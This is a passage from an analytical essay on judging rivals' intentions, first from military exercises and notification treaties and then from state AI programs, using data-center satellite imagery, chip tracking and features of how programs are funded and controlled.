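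European governments tried to make such comparisons easier by agreeing to describe their exercises in advance. At Helsinki in 1975 they promised 21 days' notice of maneuvers with more than 25,000 troops, but let each host decide whether to invite observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 made notice and observation obligatory, and gave every participant a right to short-notice inspections, which the host could not refuse. American officers used this right in August 1987 to inspect a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990 and last updated in 2011, lowered the thresholds.

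| | **Stockholm Document, 1986** | **Vienna Document, 2011** |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice period** | 42 days | 42 days |
| **Notice required from** | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks |
| **Observers required from** | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| **Exercises above 40,000 troops** | States must announce them in a yearly calendar, with early word up to two years ahead | No more than one in three years |
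| **Snap exercises** | Notice when the troops start; observers only after 72 hours | Notice when the troops start; observers only after 72 hours |

Both documents also set lower thresholds for landings from the sea and parachute drops, and the Vienna Document has separate ones for artillery and armored vehicles.

If a state that wants to use an exercise as cover follows the rules and gives notice, its neighbors have six weeks to prepare and may send observers to check whether the troops are doing what the host described. If it moves without notice, the breach is an indicator that it may be preparing to attack. A peaceful state loses little by announcing its training, so unannounced concentrations of troops should be much more common among states with something to hide. Had the Stockholm rules existed in 1968 and covered the Niemen exercise, Moscow would have had to announce it by June 11,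 before Šumava began.

The main gap in the Vienna Document's advance-notice rules is the exemption for snap exercises, which begin without warning to the troops themselves. The drafters included it because commanders need to test how their troops respond to a surprise order. Russia revived large snap exercises in 2013. On February 26, 2014, Putin ordered one with 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, and the next day Russian soldiers without insignia seized the parliament of Crimea. The exercise drew attention to Ukraine's eastern border while the operation took place in the south.

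A state can also divide one exercise into several smaller ones on paper. Russia put the total number of participants in Zapad 2021 at 200,000, but Belarus reported 12,800 on its territory, just below the level that requires observers. Russia and Belarus said that Union Resolve was too small to require notice, although NATO expected about 30,000 Russian troops in Belarus. They also described part of the exercise as a readiness check.

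The Vienna Document also lets a state demand that another explain unusual military activity within 48 hours. Ukraine made this demand of Russia on February 11, 2022, and its foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, reported two days later that Russia had not answered. The silence was some evidence of hostile plans, but weaker evidence than it would have been from a state that normally complied. Russia had been stretching the rules for years, mostly without attacking anyone afterward. Before the war, Western governments had proposed lower thresholds and tighter limits on snap exercises, but Russia had refused to negotiate them.

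## Deciding how far to trust the reading

After weighing a rival's exercises, doctrine and warning times, an analyst might put the chance that it will attack within five years at 10%. Offensive realists think ministers deciding how to respond should take little comfort from a low figure, because nobody can know another state's intentions well enough to stake a country's survival on them.

### The skeptical case

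John Mearsheimer argues in *The Gathering Storm* (2010) that observers can count a rival's ships, but its intentions exist only in the minds of its leaders, and leaders lie to foreigners. Experts still disagree about whether the Soviet Union wanted to dominate Eurasia. Even an observer who understood today's leaders perfectly would not know who will be in charge in five or ten years, or what they will want.

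China wants to protect its own shipping instead of depending on the American navy, but a fleet that can do so can also threaten other countries far from China's coast. Mearsheimer argues that China's neighbors will therefore see an offensive force, whatever Beijing plans. He also discounted China's restraint up to 2010, since it was then too weak to cause much trouble. He thinks a Chinese observer who went by the American record would judge the United States warlike, because it had been at war for 14 of the 21 years since the Cold War ended and keeps powerful forces in Asia. But he considers past conduct a poor guide to what any state will do next.

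Rosato makes the argument in more detail in his Belfer Center brief, starting with direct evidence. Only a handful of people know a government's plans for using force against a major rival. They want to keep those plans secret and can lie about them if pressed, even in a democracy.

Observers therefore turn to indirect evidence, and Rosato holds that all of it fits both peaceful and aggressive plans. A state that wants only security may seek it by destroying its rivals. Great powers seldom cut their forces deeply, because that would leave them exposed. They also have several missions, so they cannot buy only defensive weapons to reassure one rival. Membership in international institutions proves little, because nobody can make a powerful member obey the rules. Japan, for example, signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, which renounced war as an instrument of policy, and seized Manchuria three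 years later.

Like Yoder, Rosato points out that hostile states may act peacefully and peaceful states may act aggressively. Future intentions are even harder to infer, because there is no plan to discover yet.

### Rosato's four periods

In *Intentions in Great Power Politics* (2021), Rosato tests this theory on periods when great powers supposedly trusted each other. The cases are well chosen because if leaders were deeply uncertain even then, they probably are most of the time. He concludes that leaders were acutely uncertain in every case and competed for security as a result.

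The earliest case is Germany and Russia from 1871 to 1890, when Otto von Bismarck was German chancellor. He made several agreements with Russia, but in 1879 he also signed a defensive alliance with Austria-Hungary against Russia, and in 1887 senior German officers urged him to start a preventive war. Rosato argues that the period shows that even governments with close diplomatic ties did not trust each other.

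Rosato examines five episodes between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906, including disputes over Venezuela's border, a canal through Central America and the Alaskan boundary. He finds mistrust in all five, and describes Britain as quitting a contest in the Western Hemisphere between 1904 and 1906. *Great Britain and the United States in the Far East, 1895–1903* supports part of this, attributing American victories in those three disputes to power and strategic advantage. But it also finds that the victories caused little resentment in Britain, which would be odd if the British had seriously feared what the Americans would do next.

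In the third period, 1919 to 1930, Rosato again finds uncertainty and competition despite the diplomacy, both between France and Germany and between Japan and the United States. France and Germany guaranteed their common border at Locarno in 1925, yet by 1930 France was building the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications against a German invasion. Japan and the United States agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, but their navies kept planning for war with each other.

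Rosato's last case, in a chapter called *The End of the Cold War*, is the United States and the Soviet Union from 1985 to 1990. He considers early Soviet arms control offers, the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles, the withdrawal from Afghanistan and the 1988 cuts. He concludes that neither side came close to trusting the other, and that the Soviet Union stopped competing because it could no longer afford to. Mearsheimer takes a similar view in an interview, *Conversations in International Relations* (2006). He says that Gorbachev never managed to signal benign intentions, and that the West stopped being afraid because Soviet power collapsed.

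This fits Brent Scowcroft and the American intelligence agencies much better than Ronald Reagan, who decided that Soviet aims had changed while Soviet power in Eastern Europe was still intact. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-4* discusses Nicholas Wheeler's argument that leaders of hostile states can build trust by meeting in person, as Reagan and Gorbachev did. But Neville Chamberlain also came to trust Hitler by meeting him, so such trust is not always safe.

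### How much certainty cooperation needs

*Correspondence: Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015/16) includes replies by four scholars to an earlier article by Rosato. Two of them, Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd, have theories of reassurance that don't require a state to be certain of anything. In Kydd's model, benign players can cooperate even when each thinks the other is probably hostile. New evidence only has to shift the probability far enough to make cooperation the better choice.

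The other two, Mark Haas and John Owen, are known for work on ideology. Haas has argued that leaders see states with similar political ideas as less threatening, and that Gorbachev's domestic reforms did a lot to change American views of him. Owen has argued that liberal states tend to trust governments they recognize as liberal, citing the Venezuelan dispute as an example. If they are right, an observer should consider how a rival governs itself as well as its army.

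Rosato had already rejected ideology as a guide in the Belfer brief. He points out that Germany fought four other liberal great powers in the First World War. The example is weak because the German chancellor answered to the emperor, not parliament, and many people in Britain and France did not regard Germany as liberal. Rosato also writes that democracies are no more peaceful than other states. That could be true even if democracies rarely fought one another, and whether they fight one another is what matters when one democracy judges another. His point about nationalism is stronger, because two governments with the same political ideas may still want the same province.

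The book chapter *Against Optimism* extends Rosato's reply to the idea that many weak clues can add up to a dependable one. As with an army's tanks, bridging and fuel stocks, combining clues works only if they do not all follow from one decision. Rosato's pessimism is justified for clues that a single order could produce, such as a friendly speech, a canceled exercise and a new label for the doctrine. It is less convincing when each sign would require a hostile government to give up something different.

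The main disagreement is about the standard of proof. Rosato asks whether a great power can be confident that another is benign, while Glaser and Kydd ask only whether the evidence is enough to change what that power should do. A government that lowers its estimate of the chance that a rival is hostile from 50% to 20% has learned a lot, but it still can't be confident that the rival is benign.

Rosato is probably right that states can rarely be confident of a rival's intentions. But an action that fits both benign and malign aims can still be informative. To dismiss such an action as uninformative, he would have to show that it is about equally likely under either aim, which is plausible for speeches but not for the destruction of thousands of tanks.

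His own cases also include a good deal of cooperation without trust. The battleship limits of 1922 lasted until the end of 1936, and the missile treaty eliminated a class of weapons. Mearsheimer accepts that adversaries can cooperate and even become friends. One of his examples is the pact that Nazi Germany and the Soviets signed in August 1939, less than two years before Germany invaded the Soviet Union.

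### When a rival changes its mind

A correct reading of a rival's intentions can be wrong a few years later. Suppose a government knew that its neighbor was benign, but thought there was a 3% chance each year that the neighbor would turn hostile and stay that way. The probability of hostility would be about 26% after ten years. The 3% is invented, and no one knows the real rate for any country. But even excellent knowledge of present intentions is much less useful for planning ten years ahead than for planning for next spring.

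A new leader is the most obvious reason for a rival's intentions to change. Emperor Wilhelm II forced Bismarck out in March 1890, and within months the new German government had let a secret treaty with Russia lapse. By 1894 Russia had an alliance with France. Even a perfect understanding of Bismarck would have done little to help a Russian official predict that Germany would let the treaty lapse.

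New opportunities can change the plans of leaders who stay in power. When Germany defeated France and the Netherlands in 1940, it left their Asian colonies with little protection, and Japan sent troops into northern French Indochina that September. An observer could not have predicted this from Japan's forces alone, since the opportunity came from a war in Europe.

Growing power takes longer to have an effect. Mearsheimer's example is the United States, which began as 13 weak states in 1783 and spent the next 115 years expanding across the continent and pushing European powers out of the Western Hemisphere. He expects China to follow a similar course. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Can China Rise Peacefully*, however, he thinks his theory accounts for about 75% of global relations and hopes that China's rise will be an exception.

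A rival's posture can protect an observer against a later change in the rival's intentions if the posture would take a long time to reverse. Published doctrine, alert levels and manning give little protection, since a new government could change them within hours or weeks. Putting tanks in storage does not give much more. Missing capabilities are more useful, particularly landing fleets, trained river-crossing units and the supply organization for a long advance, because no leader can create them just by giving an order. A base on foreign soil is also hard to regain once given up. After Soviet troops had left Czechoslovakia and Hungary, a more aggressive leader in Moscow could not have sent them back without those countries' consent or a war.

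Treaties can keep forces apart in the same way. Under the 1979 peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, Egypt may keep only limited forces in the Sinai, and ordinarily only police in the strip nearest Israel. International observers check that it complies. In 2012 Egyptians elected Mohamed Morsi, whose movement, the Muslim Brotherhood, had long opposed the treaty. Morsi kept to the treaty, but if he had broken it, Egypt would still have had to move its armored divisions across the Sinai before they could threaten Israel. Exceptions can weaken this protection, and Israel has repeatedly agreed to let Egypt send extra troops to the Sinai to fight militants.

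The state that accepts such limits also takes a risk. As part of the 1922 bargain, the United States promised not to build new fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines. This reassured Japan, because the American navy could not easily fight in the western Pacific without strong bases there. The promise lapsed at the end of 1936, but Guam was still almost undefended when Japan attacked it in December 1941.

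Protection of this kind amounts to years of warning. If a hostile new government would need longer to build a landing fleet than the observer needs to strengthen its coast, the observer can leave the coast as it is until construction starts. It has to keep watching the shipyards, but it does not have to know who will govern its rival in ten years.

### A rule for hedging

Governments that lack this much time have to decide whether to hedge, which means paying for a precaution they may never need, such as extra brigades on the border. Suppose that hedging costs 5 units, that an attack on an unprepared country would cause a loss of 100, and that the hedge would prevent the whole loss. If *p* is the probability that the rival will attack during the period the hedge covers, hedging is worthwhile when 100*p* is greater than 5, which means when the probability of attack is above 5%.

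A 5% probability of attack can correspond to a higher probability that the rival has hostile aims. If a hostile rival has a 20% chance of attacking during the period, a government reaches the 5% threshold when it thinks there is a 25% chance that its rival is hostile.

The calculation so far ignores the security dilemma, since extra brigades may frighten a peaceful rival into arming. RAND's *Shaping China's Ambitions* (2022) makes a similar objection to Mearsheimer, warning that American policy could make the rivalry more dangerous if it assumes that China's ambitions must be militarily aggressive. If *K* is the cost of provoking a rival that would not have attacked, hedging is worthwhile when:

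*100p > 5 + K(1 − p)*

The threshold is therefore (5 + *K*)/(100 + *K*). It rises further if the hedge would prevent only half the loss.

| **Cost of provoking a peaceful rival (*K*)** | **Threshold if the hedge prevents the whole loss** | **Threshold if it prevents half the loss** |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 14% | 25% |
| 20 | 21% | 36% |
| 50 | 37% | 55% |

Glaser and Kydd's position looks strongest when provocation is very harmful. A government that puts the chance of attack at 30% and the harm from provocation at 20 should hedge, because 30% is above the 21% threshold. If it then sees its rival take a step that a peaceful state is twice as likely to take as an attacker, its estimate falls to about 18%, and it should stop hedging. One piece of fairly weak evidence has changed what it should do, even though it is still far from sure that its rival is peaceful.

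If provocation did no harm, the same government should keep hedging until its estimate falls below 5%. That would take evidence more than eight times as likely from a peaceful state as from an attacker, which is hard to find. A more destructive attack also lowers the threshold. If a surprise attack would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, the threshold is only about 2.5%, even if provocation does 20 units of harm. Rosato and Mearsheimer are mostly thinking of dangers this large, and for these a government does need something close to certainty before it stops hedging.

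Their argument goes too far if it assumes that survival outweighs every other consideration. Slenzok argues in *What Is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism* that the theory relies on an unstated assumption of this kind. If the loss were infinite, the threshold would be zero, and a state would have to arm against every country that could conceivably attack it, which no state does.

Mearsheimer does not reason this way about actual policy either. An interviewer asked him whether uncertainty about the future justified invading Iraq in 2003 to stop it from ever getting nuclear weapons. He replied that he had weighed the pros and cons and preferred containment, even if that meant living with a nuclear-armed Iraq. He remained uncertain about Iraq's future intentions but judged that a preventive war would do more harm than the danger justified.

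The rule also affects what Rosato's historical cases can prove. Fortifications like the Maginot Line cannot invade anyone, so they provoke a peaceful neighbor very little, and France could have had good reason to build them even if it saw only a 10% chance of a German attack. Britain could leave the Western Hemisphere without trusting the United States, because the growing German fleet made it more expensive to keep warships far from home. If the cost of a hedge rises from 5 units to 30, the threshold rises from 5% to 30% even when the hedge provokes no one. A state's defense spending is therefore a poor measure of how much it distrusts a rival, and Rosato's evidence from what leaders said and wrote about each other is better.

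A government that cannot determine its rival's intentions can still prepare for an attack in less provocative ways. Mines, fortifications, better surveillance and factories that can resume production would frighten a peaceful neighbor less than armored brigades at the border. If they protect the country about as well as the brigades would, they are also worth buying at a lower probability of attack.

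## What can be seen of an AI program

A state's AI program is the organizations, computing capacity, people and rules through which it and its companies develop advanced AI. In 2026, outsiders can measure parts of such a program quite well, but they mostly learn what it could do rather than what the state intends. Knowing a rival's capabilities also offers less reassurance with AI than with some military forces. An island whose neighbor has no landing fleet can feel safe from invasion for several years, whoever governs the neighbor, because a fleet takes years to build. A state can turn much of its AI equipment to a new purpose without building anything.

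### Why the usual measures leave aims open

Observers usually compare AI programs by their chips, data centers, power supply and models' test scores. *AI data centers*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists 96 large AI data centers with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. It gives each site's compute, its capacity to train and run AI models, as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. It puts Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7% of that.

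Like a count of tanks, these figures measure capacity but do not show its purpose. Companies may use the same data center to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. A model can also have both civilian and military uses. Hickey (2024) points out in *The GPT Dilemma* that a model trained to help with medical diagnosis could sort battlefield casualties, and that one built for customer support could analyze intelligence. An observer therefore has to find out whether a use is military before asking whether it is offensive or defensive.

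In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Its civilian and military uses look alike, and both sectors depend on it so heavily that inspectors could not check one without learning the other's secrets. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant, by contrast, learn little about a country's armed forces.

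Even a purely commercial AI program can alter the military balance. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million top programmers. Such a model could upset the balance between cyber attack and defense even if the company only wanted to sell software. A rival government would have good reason to worry, but it would have learned almost nothing from the announcement about the US government's plans.

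Another weakness of test scores is that they cover only the models outsiders can test. Developers can also cheaply change a model's abilities by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small, specialized dataset.

### What outsiders can detect

A large AI data center is hard to hide because it has to get rid of so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts identify one in satellite images by its cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. They count the cooling units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the units can remove, then use that to estimate how much power the computers draw. At a Google site in Omaha, this method gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, though the true share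 could be from 30% to 79%.

Images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates when individual buildings began operating by the colored blur of turning fans and, in one case, by cars parked outside. For another building, it relies on a local government notice that the building had passed its completion check. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses a NASA satellite to measure exhaust from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2.

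Satellite imagery is a useful check on company announcements. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, said its steel structures were complete. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* shows that the foundations were still unfinished less than three weeks earlier.

Smaller data centers are much harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit for reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site a tenth that size has cooling equipment like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. One automated classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. The test was small, and intelligence agencies may do better.

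A state that tries to hide a site can hide a larger one. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they thought the larger size would be hard to conceal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts. The reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply that much, so a state might not need to use the public grid. Sales records narrow the search. Analysts have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and could probably trace many of the rest, but perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking suppliers of other specialized data center parts who their customers are.

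AI research is harder to detect than large-scale training. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), chips and data centers are the only inputs to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and the research needs relatively few chips. Investigators can search financial records for unusual hiring or chip rentals, but these searches work best against people who are not trying to hide.

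An observer who finds no sign of military work at a site should be slow to call it civilian. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) applies similar caution to data centers. It lists 9,946 of them but identifies specific public evidence of AI use at only 181 locations, and it leaves the others unresolved instead of assuming that they do no AI work.

### Matching military posture to an AI program

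Each feature of military posture has a rough counterpart in an AI program, but the AI version is usually quicker to change or harder to see.

| Military posture | AI program | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Force structure** | Division of compute between public services, internal research and government work | Armies take years to reorganize, but operators can reassign chips within hours |
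| **Basing** | Siting, hardening and isolation from outside networks | Distance from a border matters little, because people can use a model from far away |
| **Readiness** | Time needed to turn civilian capacity to military use | Civilian chips are already running, so there may be no call-up to notice |
| **Exercises** | Wargames and trials | Many take place on servers, with no troops moving |
| **Doctrine** | Published strategy and rules of use | Companies write many of the rules and can change them without retraining anyone |

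How a program divides its compute between customers and internal work would probably reveal the most, if outsiders could see it. A program that uses nine-tenths of its chips to serve paying customers has different priorities from one that keeps nine-tenths for itself. But heavy spending of compute on internal research could indicate either a company racing its competitors or a state seeking a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead so large that the state could impose its will on every rival and keep doing so. Telling the two apart depends partly on who commands and funds the work.

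Satellite images show a site's total capacity but not how the operator divides that capacity. Who uses the site may also be unknown. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a Chinese site with the computing power of about 123,000 Nvidia H100 chips that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, "possibly" owns and uses. A site's users can also change without any construction. Trivium China (2026), a research firm, reports that xAI leased its entire Colossus 1 campus to Anthropic, a rival AI company.

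Listed companies' filings give total spending on equipment and revenue for each part of the business, but they rarely break down compute by purpose. Procurement records name some government customers. In 2025, for example, the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Epoch AI estimates that building a data center and filling it with chips costs $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, $200 million would pay for a site of about 5 megawatts, which is too small for satellites to detect reliably. Secret contracts don't appear in public records, so a list of published ones gives only a minimum.

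Basing has sometimes made military technology easy to tell from civilian technology. Vaynman and Volpe note that the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way in the 1960s. By the 1970s, their armed forces had put missiles in hardened underground silos in remote places, while their space agencies still launched rockets from pads above ground. Military AI might become similarly recognizable if it ran on its own hardware and isolated networks.

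At present, a data center's location is weak evidence of intent. Remote sites may be chosen because land and electricity are cheap there, and companies build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Images taken during construction may reveal unusually thick walls or underground halls, but a state that fears an attack would build these as readily as one planning to seek dominance. In the same volume, the RAND political scientist Karl Mueller observes that most measures to protect AI facilities add little offensive power, although they conflict with attempts to reassure a rival by staying vulnerable. Satellites cannot show whether a building's computers are connected to the internet, and isolation alone would not prove much, because companies also isolate computers to protect their models from theft.

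### How fast civilian capacity could change its use

Vaynman and Volpe expect that militaries could convert some civilian AI systems to military use in hours instead of months, because changing software is faster than rebuilding hardware. Hickey lists slower steps, including developing the military application, connecting it to existing defense systems, testing it and training people to use it. In July 2024 Hickey thought civilian advances were contributing little to military capability, largely because models were not reliable enough. Models have improved a lot since then, so unreliability is now a weaker barrier, but militaries still have to complete the organizational steps.

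These estimates are compatible because they cover different parts of the conversion. Suppose a government needs one day to reassign chips, seven days to fine-tune a model, two months to test it, and six months to connect it to secure networks while staff learn to use it. The whole conversion takes a little over eight months, but only eight days if the government has already done the testing, networking and training. These times are invented, but they show why an observer should pay more attention to the slow preparations than to the number of chips.

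Some of those preparations leave public traces. Companies advertise for staff with security clearances, and governments announce partnerships. In November 2024 Anthropic said it had put its Claude model in a Top Secret computing environment so that the US nuclear security agency could assess the model's risks. Installing a model on a secret network for safety testing also removes one of the delays in adopting it for other work.

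A large diversion of compute might also be noticeable through its effect on customers. The Soviet army took trucks from the civilian economy when it prepared to invade Czechoslovakia, and a government that took over many AI chips would similarly leave customers with slower service or higher prices. But the government might not need many chips. Data centers typically use 60 to 80% of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, partly because some machines are idle. A military planning staff could probably use some of this spare capacity without anyone outside noticing.

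### Trials, publications and rules of use

Trials of AI in weapons are easier to observe than trials on a headquarters computer, because drones have to fly and ships have to sail. The hardware may also show that a system has a limited purpose. Hickey gives the example of Aegis, an American missile defense system that could stop short- and medium-range missiles but was of little use against Russia's longer-range ones. The United States could therefore deploy it against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia's deterrent. A general-purpose model is less reassuring, because it may also be able to do tasks its operators never mentioned.

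A wargame in which officers use AI to plan a campaign resembles the Warsaw Pact's staff exercises, and learning that it took place may require a spy. Research papers, job advertisements and contracts for simulation software can show that a military is interested in AI planning. But all large militaries probably are, so this evidence reveals less about a military's aims than the scenario it rehearses would.

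Researchers can also reveal a program when they stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb. The same clue is much weaker in AI, because leading companies already keep their best methods secret from competitors. It would be stronger evidence if a whole university department that used to publish freely suddenly stopped.

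Most published AI strategy is weak evidence of intentions, because a rival could publish the same statements whatever it intended. China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is consistent with seeking either prosperity or dominance. The US Defense Department requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over autonomous weapons, but an outsider cannot tell from the phrase what an officer must do before a weapon fires. A company's rules of use may forbid certain military work, but the company can rewrite them and cannot enforce them on people who have downloaded the model.

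Fine-tuning data is the nearest counterpart to a restricted army manual. Hickey argues that it would reveal more about a developer's purposes than the large, general body of text used earlier in training. Planting false examples in it to mislead observers would also make the model worse at its intended task. But a foreign observer is about as unlikely to see this data as a rival's war plans.

### The dispute over observing progress

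In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence that depends on states observing each other's AI programs. In "Superintelligence Strategy", they argued that no major power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Each would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the others to disable the project. This deterrence, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, requires states to notice a dangerous project in time and to distinguish it from ordinary commercial work. They thought spying on rival projects would be relatively easy and that AI tools could help with verification later.

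AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) raises four objections to such deterrence. Chips, data centers and compute are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm or more efficient use of data can matter as much. Progress may also come in bursts too fast for intelligence services to follow. Development is spread over at least a dozen American laboratories and others abroad, many with several sites. Finally, spying meant to prevent conflict could cause a crisis, since an agent who can measure a rival's progress can often also steal the technology.

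The article's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released its R1 model in January 2025. DeepSeek spent considerably less on R1 than American companies spent on their leading models, and it credited better algorithms for part of the saving. Anyone who judged the company by its data centers would therefore have underestimated it. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

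The R1 case is good evidence that observers can misjudge capability, but it does not show that they would miss a bid for dominance. DeepSeek published its model, so rivals could study it within days. They could not do this with a secret program, so its capability would be even harder to judge. Efficient methods have not removed the demand for large sites, however. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia. The site would have a capacity of about one gigawatt and might begin partial operations in late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek has not confirmed the plan, but if it goes ahead, foreign analysts will be able to watch the construction for months.

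The objection about speed seems the most serious, because fast progress would leave foreign governments less time to act on a warning. If a laboratory could go from a breakthrough to a decisive advantage in three weeks, and foreign analysts needed four weeks to recognize the breakthrough, they would have no warning. Nobody knows whether progress could be that fast.

Vaynman and Volpe are more optimistic that outsiders can observe breakthroughs, because private companies lead the field and want publicity. But they warn that a state could use this openness as cover for military applications. If they are right, foreign governments could follow a rival's progress fairly closely and still not know how the rival intended to use it.

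### A stockpile of chips

AI Frontiers describes how this could go wrong. The United States might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service to rent computing power to businesses and public bodies. American officials would then act against a threat that doesn't exist.

China has programs much like the one in the example. "East Data, West Compute" moves data processing from the crowded east to the west, where electricity is cheaper. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that the program aimed to raise national capacity to 300 exaflops, or 300 quintillion calculations a second, in 2025. Demand has grown too. Chinese AI models processed about 100 billion tokens, or pieces of text, a day in early 2024 and 140 trillion a day in March 2026, a 1,400-fold increase, according to official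 figures in The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*.

Suppose that two American analysts see the same Chinese stockpile of chips. Both start with a 10% estimate that China is making a secret bid for dominance, and both think that 90% of states making such a bid would stockpile chips. The first analyst has not thought of the cloud service and believes that only 5% of states with peaceful plans would build such a stockpile. The likelihood ratio is 18, and the estimate rises to 67%. The second knows about the cloud program and the growth in demand, and thinks that 60% of states with peaceful plans would do the same, which gives a ratio of 1.5 and an estimate of 14%. If their government acts above 21%, one of the thresholds in the earlier hedging example, it will act on the first estimate but not on the second. All these numbers are invented.

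How a state uses the chips is better evidence than the stockpile. Suppose 80% of peaceful states would install them within a year at sites that sell computing time to the public, compared with 20% of states making a secret bid. If ordinary customers can rent the chips, the second analyst's estimate falls from 14% to 4%. If instead 60% of states making a secret bid would open such a service as cover, the estimate falls only to 11%.

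If no customers have appeared after a year, and few states would bother with a cover service, the estimate rises to 40%, which still leaves a peaceful explanation more likely. Beijing has repeatedly warned local officials against overbuilding, so some of the chips may be idle because nobody wants to rent them.

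## Reading aims from how an AI program is organized

Satellite images can reveal a stockpile of AI chips but not who decides how the chips are used. Evidence of that comes from contracts, budgets, laws and orders to staff, and much of it is public, even in China.

Kot (2025) points out in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that Washington has worried much less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's technological rise. Kot argues that observers find it harder to tell civilian from military technology when a state has strong control over private companies and when its civilian and military industries are closely integrated. If so, the same data center can look more or less threatening depending on the country it is in.

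### Eight features and what they could mean

In the table below, the hostile explanation is that the state is seeking decisive strategic advantage. The last column is a rough estimate of how much such a state would lose by arranging the feature to look harmless.

| Feature | Hostile explanation | Innocent explanation | Cost of faking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who funds and commands** | The government pays for the leading models and directs the work | The state buys a service, or pays for science that companies neglect | Medium: officials can give orders informally, but large payments leave traces |
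| **Civilian or military control** | Defense officials decide what the largest models do | The armed forces run their own tools, like any big customer | Low: a civilian ministry can act as a front |
| **Secrecy rules and clearances** | Core researchers need clearances because the state wants to hide its aim | Companies and governments both fear theft | High: open work would inform rivals |
| **Staff moving into closed work** | The state is gathering experts for a secret project | Closed laboratories pay better | Medium to high: experts are scarce, and colleagues notice when they leave |
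| **Limits on publication and open release** | The state is keeping its best methods for itself | Companies want to sell access or prevent misuse | Medium: a state can release its second-best model |
| **Standing of safety bodies** | Leaders want nobody able to stop the project | Leaders want less paperwork | Low for an advisory body, high for one that can halt work |
| **Procurement terms** | The military is buying tools for a disarming attack | Every army wants tools that work | Medium: contracts can be secret, but suppliers need true instructions |
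| **Legal limits on use** | Leaders want to act without anyone's consent | Most governments keep emergency powers | Low where leaders control the courts, higher elsewhere |

Private ownership does not prove civilian control. During the Second World War, the chemical company DuPont built reactors for the American atomic bomb, and the University of California managed the laboratory that designed it, but the US Army commanded the project. An observer who knew only the scientists' employers would have thought much of the project was civilian.

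An official body for coordinating civilian and military work can also be a misleading sign of how closely the two are integrated. Kot warns that a government may create one because the two sectors are too far apart. Kot cites research finding that the United States has a larger and more mature system than China, with public and private institutions more deeply integrated, though American officials often treat China's national strategy of "military-civil fusion" as unusual and threatening. The American system developed over decades and so needed less central planning.

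Secrecy rules usually predate AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes American Special Access Programs, which protect the most sensitive military technology. The defense secretary can "waive" normal reporting on such a program, so that only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about it. The United States could therefore hide an AI weapon from most of Congress. It could have done so under either explanation, so a rival can learn almost nothing from the rule's existence. A rival could learn more from a change in the rule, but might misunderstand it. Patell and Guest note that if Washington banned waivers for weapons developed with AI, a rival might conclude that such weapons were on the way.

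### The United States in late 2026

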